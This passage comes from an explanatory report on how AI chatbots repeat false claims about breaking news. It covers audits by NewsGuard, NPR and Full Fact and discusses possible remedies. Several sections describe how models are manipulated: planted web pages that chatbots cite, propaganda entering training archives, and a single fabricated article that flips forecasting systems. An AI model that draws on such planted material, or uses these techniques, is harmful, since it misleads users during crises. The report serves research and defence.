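Timing could explain part of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test the month after NewsGuard publicly debunked the claims. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) recorded a 24% fail rate on Pravda's claims, down from 52% in March. In November, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney gave ChatGPT and Copilot two of NewsGuard's March prompts, and both chatbots called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers (UTS, 2025). However, Sadeghi writes that some chatbots in the May audit no longer linked to the Pravda network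 but repeated the same claims from other Russian propaganda sites.

The two tests also differed in the chatbots they covered and the wording of their prompts. NewsGuard included Perplexity and Pi, which did badly in its August audit. NewsGuard asked why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, whereas Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) report in *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* that their prompt produced no Pravda citations.

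Alyukov and colleagues call their study preliminary. It repeats 13 prompts 32 times each, so its 416 responses provide far less independent evidence than responses to 416 different prompts would. The prompts were all in English, and the chatbots may do worse in other languages. NewsGuard's *January 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) found fail rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese. Sadeghi also cites tests in which chatbots were especially likely to link to Pravda in languages with little reliable content, such as Gaelic and Finnish.

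The data-void explanation fits the evidence better than the claim that Pravda has "infected" chatbots generally. But the two explanations overlap, because a network that publishes millions of articles will supply the only pages on many obscure subjects. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda deliberately exploits voids, since it copies popular and obscure stories alike, but its intention makes no difference to someone whose question leads to one of its pages.

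If Pravda affects chatbots' training as well as their searches, the effect may be harder to remove. A developer can block a website from a chatbot's searches, but may have to retrain a model to remove something it has learned. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. The archive held 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, which is still a tiny fraction of the roughly two billion pages in each monthly release.

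To check whether a model had memorised such material, DFRLab's researchers gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed it almost word for word. But it could not reproduce articles from another Russian propaganda site with nearly 10,000 pages in the archive, so a site's inclusion in the archive doesn't guarantee that a model learns its text. The researchers could not run a meaningful test on Pravda because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

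### Chatbots compared with search engines

A chatbot's false-claim rate is hard to interpret without a comparison to ordinary search. The American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to make that comparison in July 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* used 15 false narratives that Russia, China and Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading question for each narrative, and left out malicious prompts. They put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, and to four search engines.

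On average, the chatbots debunked the false narrative about three-quarters of the time. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise.

To decide whether a response counted as a debunk, NPR checked whether it began with a direct and accurate answer, analysed the claim or its sources correctly, and reached the right conclusion. A warning late in the response was not enough. Meta AI failed this test on a question about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying in France illegally. It attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

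To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted a chatbot answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the false narrative at all. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. This standard was generous to search engines, since one good link was enough to pass even if a reader might have overlooked it. The chatbots still failed less often.

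The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links. They debunked most of the narratives overall, but Google's usually succeeded, Microsoft Bing's failed most of the time, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result comes from a small sample. Microsoft said its summaries drew on search results and encouraged users to check the sources. The failed queries that NPR shared with the company no longer produce a summary.

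Google objected that the questions were "rare" and did not represent normal use, and that many of the answers counted as failures contained useful context and links. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. The point about rarity applies to all these audits, because they measure how chatbots respond when asked about a false claim. If one news question in a hundred concerned such a claim, and a chatbot failed on a quarter of those, it would mislead the user once in 400 news questions.

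Rare questions can become common for a few hours. During the Israel-Iran war, Grok posted 312 replies about a single fake video. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregate data on how people use their chatbots, which could show how often such surges happen.

### True claims and the first hours

NewsGuard, NPR, and Alyukov and colleagues tested only false claims, so a chatbot that rejected every surprising story would have scored perfectly. These audits would not have detected the error made by chatbots that denied Maduro's capture. A fairer test of chatbots on breaking news would mix true and false reports and give credit for saying that the facts are not yet known.

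The results also age quickly. NewsGuard's audits in January and May 2026 both used ChatGPT-5.2, and AI companies have released newer models since then.

The largest gap in these audits is that none reports how the false-claim rate changes from hour to hour after a claim appears. NewsGuard can list a claim as provably false only after somebody has established the facts, by which point the data void has begun to close. It tests claims in the month they are spreading, while some of NPR's narratives were about seven months old. The Cargolux test is unusual in having a stated delay, six days after the first posts. Full Fact (2026) came closer to measuring the effect of time by questioning chatbots before and after its own fact checks appeared.

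## What reduces false answers

### Choosing the chatbot and wording the question

People who ask a chatbot about an hour-old event can choose which chatbot to use and how to word the question. Guerra and colleagues tested whether either choice protects them from false answers. They invented 56 claims about which the web had little or no information, and published one harmless page for each. One page explained why so many small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were red. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro a short question about each claim, in neutral, excited and sceptical versions, and collected 504 responses.

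The planted page surfaced in 31% of the responses, nearly always as a cited source. It never surfaced when it was on a new site that the researchers left search engines to find on their own. Claims that attached invented details to recent events had the highest odds of surfacing, at 3.57 times the average across the five types of data void. That estimate is rough because it rests on only ten claims, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 8.2. The page about green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi surfaced in all nine responses. A page that tied an invented claim to the Epstein files, which news organisations had covered heavily, surfaced in one of nine.

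Neither the choice of chatbot nor sceptical wording reliably kept out the planted pages. They surfaced in 28% of responses to sceptical questions and 31% of responses to neutral ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Only 26.8% of the 149 responses that used or cited a planted page expressed any doubt about it, but such warnings were more common after sceptical questions (18 of 44) than after neutral ones (8 of 50). Overall, about 25% of neutral questions led to a planted claim with no warning, compared with about 15% of sceptical ones. Sceptical questions are therefore worth asking, mostly because they bring more warnings.

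The planted page surfaced more often when the question repeated the rumour's wording. When the researchers added two phrases from the page to the neutral question, it surfaced in 39% of responses. They advise short, sceptical prompts. After a shooting, for instance, "Have the police named a suspect?" is safer than a question that includes the name circulating on social media.

The experiment differed from a crisis in ways that could have raised or lowered the rates. The events were benign, such as trade fairs and conferences. Guerra and colleagues collected the responses 25 days after launching the pages, whereas search engines may not yet have found a page that is an hour old. But they published only one page per claim, while a real rumour usually has many pages and posts repeating it.

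The choice of chatbot matters more when good pages are available to cite. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) compared four chatbots and found that they differed substantially in the credibility of the sources they cited. Facebook was among the ten most cited sites for most of them, but not for Perplexity. Whether the user asked as a believer or as a fact-checker made less difference. These results are compatible with the planted-page experiment, where careful selection could achieve little because there were hardly any other pages to select.

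Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, recommends following a chatbot's first answer by telling it to look at the evidence and sources again and summarise them. He told NPR that the second answer is usually better, though he was speaking from experience rather than measurement. Asking again can't find reports that haven't been written yet, so waiting an hour before doing so may help more.

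Readers still need to open the links. NPR describes research at Washington University in St. Louis in which the cited sources failed to support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Most of the unsupported claims had no citation, and a small fraction were fabrications. However, telling people to do their own research carries a risk during a data void. In Siegel Family Endowment's *AI and the Search for Truth*, the researcher Kylan Rutherford recalls an earlier finding that searching helped people judge misinformation when Google returned reliable links, but could increase their belief in it when such links were scarce.

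### Publishing reliable information sooner

Since February 2026, Full Fact has tested what happens when a reliable page appears. Before publishing a fact check, its reporters ask ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models a neutral question about the claim. They ask again once the article is online. In the first five months they found 39 major errors, listing 33 from before publication and six from after. Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked at either stage, so these numbers can't be used to calculate an error rate or measure the improvement.

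The individual cases are more informative. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all treated a fake picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane as real, and all answered correctly after the fact check appeared. Grok and one Gemini model got other claims wrong at first, including an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances, and cited Full Fact's articles when they later answered correctly. Those citations are good evidence that the articles helped, although Full Fact did not compare these claims with any it had left unchecked.

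Some errors continued after fact checks were published. Two Gemini models still treated an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real, while Grok and another Gemini model corrected their answers using the fact check. Grok also stopped attributing an invented quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor.

OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer interfaces rather than the products most people use. OpenAI added that the prompts linked to social media posts instead of including the images or videos themselves, which matters because most of the errors concerned pictures and footage. Google said that Gemini's website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. But Google retested the claims after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks were already online, so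 the result is little evidence of what users would have seen before the fact checks were published.

Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, and other researchers also found that fact checks can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. Wack told NPR that his working paper finds more inaccurate answers where questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* measures the effect of fact checks in 2,268 responses from four models to 63 fabrications by state-sponsored influence operations. The models correctly rejected 93% of the fabrications that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, and 76% of those that no such organisation had. They repeated the disinformation in only 3% of responses, but another 16% would have left users unable to tell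 whether the claim was true.

The fact checks may not explain the whole 17-point gap. Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent claims, which other reliable sources are also more likely to have covered. The overall rejection rate of 81% also implies that only about three in ten fabrications had a fact check, so the 93% figure is based on roughly 18 or 19 stories.

Training a chatbot on fact checks is too slow to help with breaking news, but it can help when an old rumour returns. A fact check that the chatbot finds by searching can help the same day. Either way, the fact check has to contain the terms that people will look up. Lawfare gives the example of invented stories about Volodymyr Zelensky's luxury purchases, which named a particular hotel in Cyprus and a villa in Tuscany. A search for either building might never turn up a general article about Ukrainian corruption.

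The main cost of fact-checking is labour. Full Fact published more than 750 fact checks and related pieces in 2025, and for each one somebody first had to establish the facts. This takes time, and more money can't entirely remove the delay. Police and other authorities can shorten it by publishing what they know and stating what they don't. *A system under strain* (Full Fact, 2026) found that the UK has no clear system for resolving such uncertainty in a crisis, and proposed a national unit to coordinate the response.

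### Warnings and declining to answer

Google developed three notices to tell users that search results may be unreliable, that nothing matches the search well, or that the results are changing quickly. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) collected 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media and ran them through Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. About 1% of the queries produced a notice, and nearly all of these were about poor matches. The warning about unreliable results appeared for 301 queries in October 2023 and for none in September 2024. The quality of the websites in the results had barely changed, so the researchers suspect that Google had withdrawn the warning.

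Google showed the warning inconsistently while it existed. In June 2024, Robertson and colleagues repeated the 301 queries 73 times, a few hours apart. The warning appeared every time for 40 queries, never for 166, and only sometimes for 90, even when the search results were very similar. The researchers estimated that 29 to 58 times as many results pages should have carried the warning as did. The exact multiple is uncertain because they based the estimate on a model trained on Google's own inconsistent use of the warning.

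The notice about fast-changing results, the one most relevant to breaking news, appeared for only two queries in each of the first two rounds and ten in the last. But people had shared these queries between 2006 and 2023, so few could still have been about a developing story when the researchers ran them. The study can't show how often Google displays the notice in a real crisis.

Robertson and colleagues did not test whether chatbots pass such notices on. In the planted-page experiment, chatbots rarely added their own warnings when only one source backed a claim. Wack told NPR that a warning does little good if the reader has to scroll past several repetitions of the false claim to reach it.

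Hedged answers can also mislead people. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) found that people became more likely to believe false headlines when a chatbot said it was unsure about them. The experiment used a much older version of ChatGPT, but any vague answer could plausibly have the same effect. "As of 4 p.m., police have not released a name" is more useful than "This may or may not be true" because readers learn what is missing, who would know, and that the answer may be out of date after 4 p.m.

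The time stated in such an answer has to be the time of its newest source. When Perplexity denied Maduro's capture, it described him as president "as of late 2025", which a careful reader could have noticed was before the raid. The mistake was to treat the lack of newer information as evidence that nothing had happened.

A chatbot can also decline to answer altogether, as many did in 2024 before non-responses fell to zero in NewsGuard's audits. Whether that is wise depends on how likely the answer is to be right. Suppose a correct answer has a value of $g$, a false answer does harm $h$, and declining is worth nothing. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering is better on average when

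$$pg > (1-p)h, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{h}{g+h}.$$

If an answer has a 90% chance of being correct ($p = 0.9$), declining is better only if a false answer does more than nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Most of the chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested were at least that accurate on multiple-choice questions about same-day news. Refusing to discuss any recent events would therefore withhold many correct answers to prevent a smaller number of false ones. It would also have withheld accurate reports of the raid on Venezuela, which were online within hours.

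The case for declining to answer is stronger when someone asks for a gunman's name before the police have released it. The chance of a correct answer is low, and a false one can put an innocent person in danger. A chatbot that names no one but reports what the authorities have confirmed avoids most of the harm and withholds very little.

This approach requires the chatbot to detect when its evidence is weak, which language models do poorly. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) tested systems that forecast events from news articles. In systems that retrieved material once, adding one fabricated article reversed the forecast in 60% of cases. In more elaborate systems, where the fabricated article was one of about 22 passages, it reversed the forecast in 39–46% of cases. The other passages diluted the fabrication's effect, but the systems did not treat it as suspect. Forecasting differs from answering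 questions about the news, but a chatbot that can't detect a lone fabrication won't be able to tell when to withhold an answer.

### Restricting the sources

A company can limit a chatbot to sources with a good record. NewsGuard sells ratings of news sites for this purpose, and in March 2025 it launched a service that gives AI companies real-time data on foreign influence operations and the false stories they spread (NewsGuard, 2025). *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (NewsGuard, 2025), a press release from the seller, promises guardrails that "completely" detoxify affected models. A list of known falsehoods can stop an old story from returning, but it can't include a rumour that began twenty minutes ago and that nobody has checked.

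Ratings also don't help when a trusted outlet makes a mistake, as happened with the Cargolux claim. Strict filtering can make such an error more persuasive, because the remaining sources all look trustworthy.

Ratings are also least informative about the outlets that may be closest to an event. In *MEDIAREF* (2026), language models wrote background checks on news organisations from material they found online. The checks on local newspapers were often vague or empty. Among 34 local outlets, 80% scored no higher than 1 for verifiability. Few outsiders had assessed these outlets, so there was little evidence for or against their credibility. A chatbot that excludes every outlet without a strong rating may leave out the only ones with reporters at the scene.

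Excluding social media posts would remove many rumours at their source, but it would also remove some corrections. Grok's replies about the fake Tel Aviv airport video, for example, improved once it could cite a Community Note. A better rule would admit posts from organisations with direct knowledge, such as the police or the airline involved, and treat anonymous posts as unconfirmed. That requires the chatbot to check who runs an account, and impostors are common in a crisis.

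Requiring two independent sources would address the problem of copied reports, but Guerra and colleagues point out that a data void may contain too few independent sources to compare. The rule would then delay true reports as well as false ones. During the first hour, that delay may be acceptable for an accusation against a named person, but it is not acceptable for an evacuation order from a local authority.

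Licences from publishers can give a chatbot access to reliable reporting that it could not otherwise use, but they can also leave gaps. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that chatbots which respect publishers' terms may find BBC reporting harder to retrieve. A chatbot that obeys a publisher's block may rely on worse free pages instead. Lawfare warns that some data is increasingly available only to particular companies, so two people asking the same question could get answers from very different sources. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *Background Report AI workstream* (2026) proposes that governments support reliable media outlets through licensing arrangements, levies and subsidies, and consider requiring AI products to link to those outlets. It argues that no single measure will be enough.

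### What companies promise and what the law requires

The companies describe their aims in broad terms. OpenAI referred NPR to its Model Spec, its guidelines for model behavior, under which models should "focus on evidence-based information from reliable sources". Anthropic told NPR that it designs Claude to provide accurate and balanced information and to point out when claims are in dispute or sources may have a particular viewpoint. NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a false narrative than when it succeeded. Meta described protections at every stage, from filtering training data to safety training. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, did not respond, and X did not reply to Full Fact.

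OpenAI also told Euronews (2026) that it has teams working to disrupt low-credibility and covert influence operations. A source familiar with Anthropic said it has a similar team. This work may help against organised campaigns, but many breaking-news rumours come from ordinary users who misread a screenshot or guess at a suspect's name.

Google told NPR that it had already updated some of the answers in the test, and DuckDuckGo said it continuously fixes answers that users flag. These fixes only help people who ask after the correction, and during a crisis, most people may ask before anyone notices the error.

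None of these statements commits a company to a particular standard for the first hours of an event, such as not naming a suspect before the authorities do. They also give outsiders no way to check whether performance has improved. Full Fact says no independent public-interest body systematically evaluates the accuracy and timeliness of AI services, and is developing its own benchmark to fill part of that gap.

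Few laws specifically address this problem. The European Union requires large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks from their services, but these general duties set no accuracy standard for a chatbot's answers about breaking news. In its 2026 report on the UK, Full Fact recommends that the British government introduce similar duties that expressly cover AI systems. Its recommendations to the government also call for companies to maintain crisis plans that outsiders can audit and test, and to make their AI systems clearly state their sources, uncertainty and limitations. Full Fact finds that existing legislation lags behind the threats described in the report.
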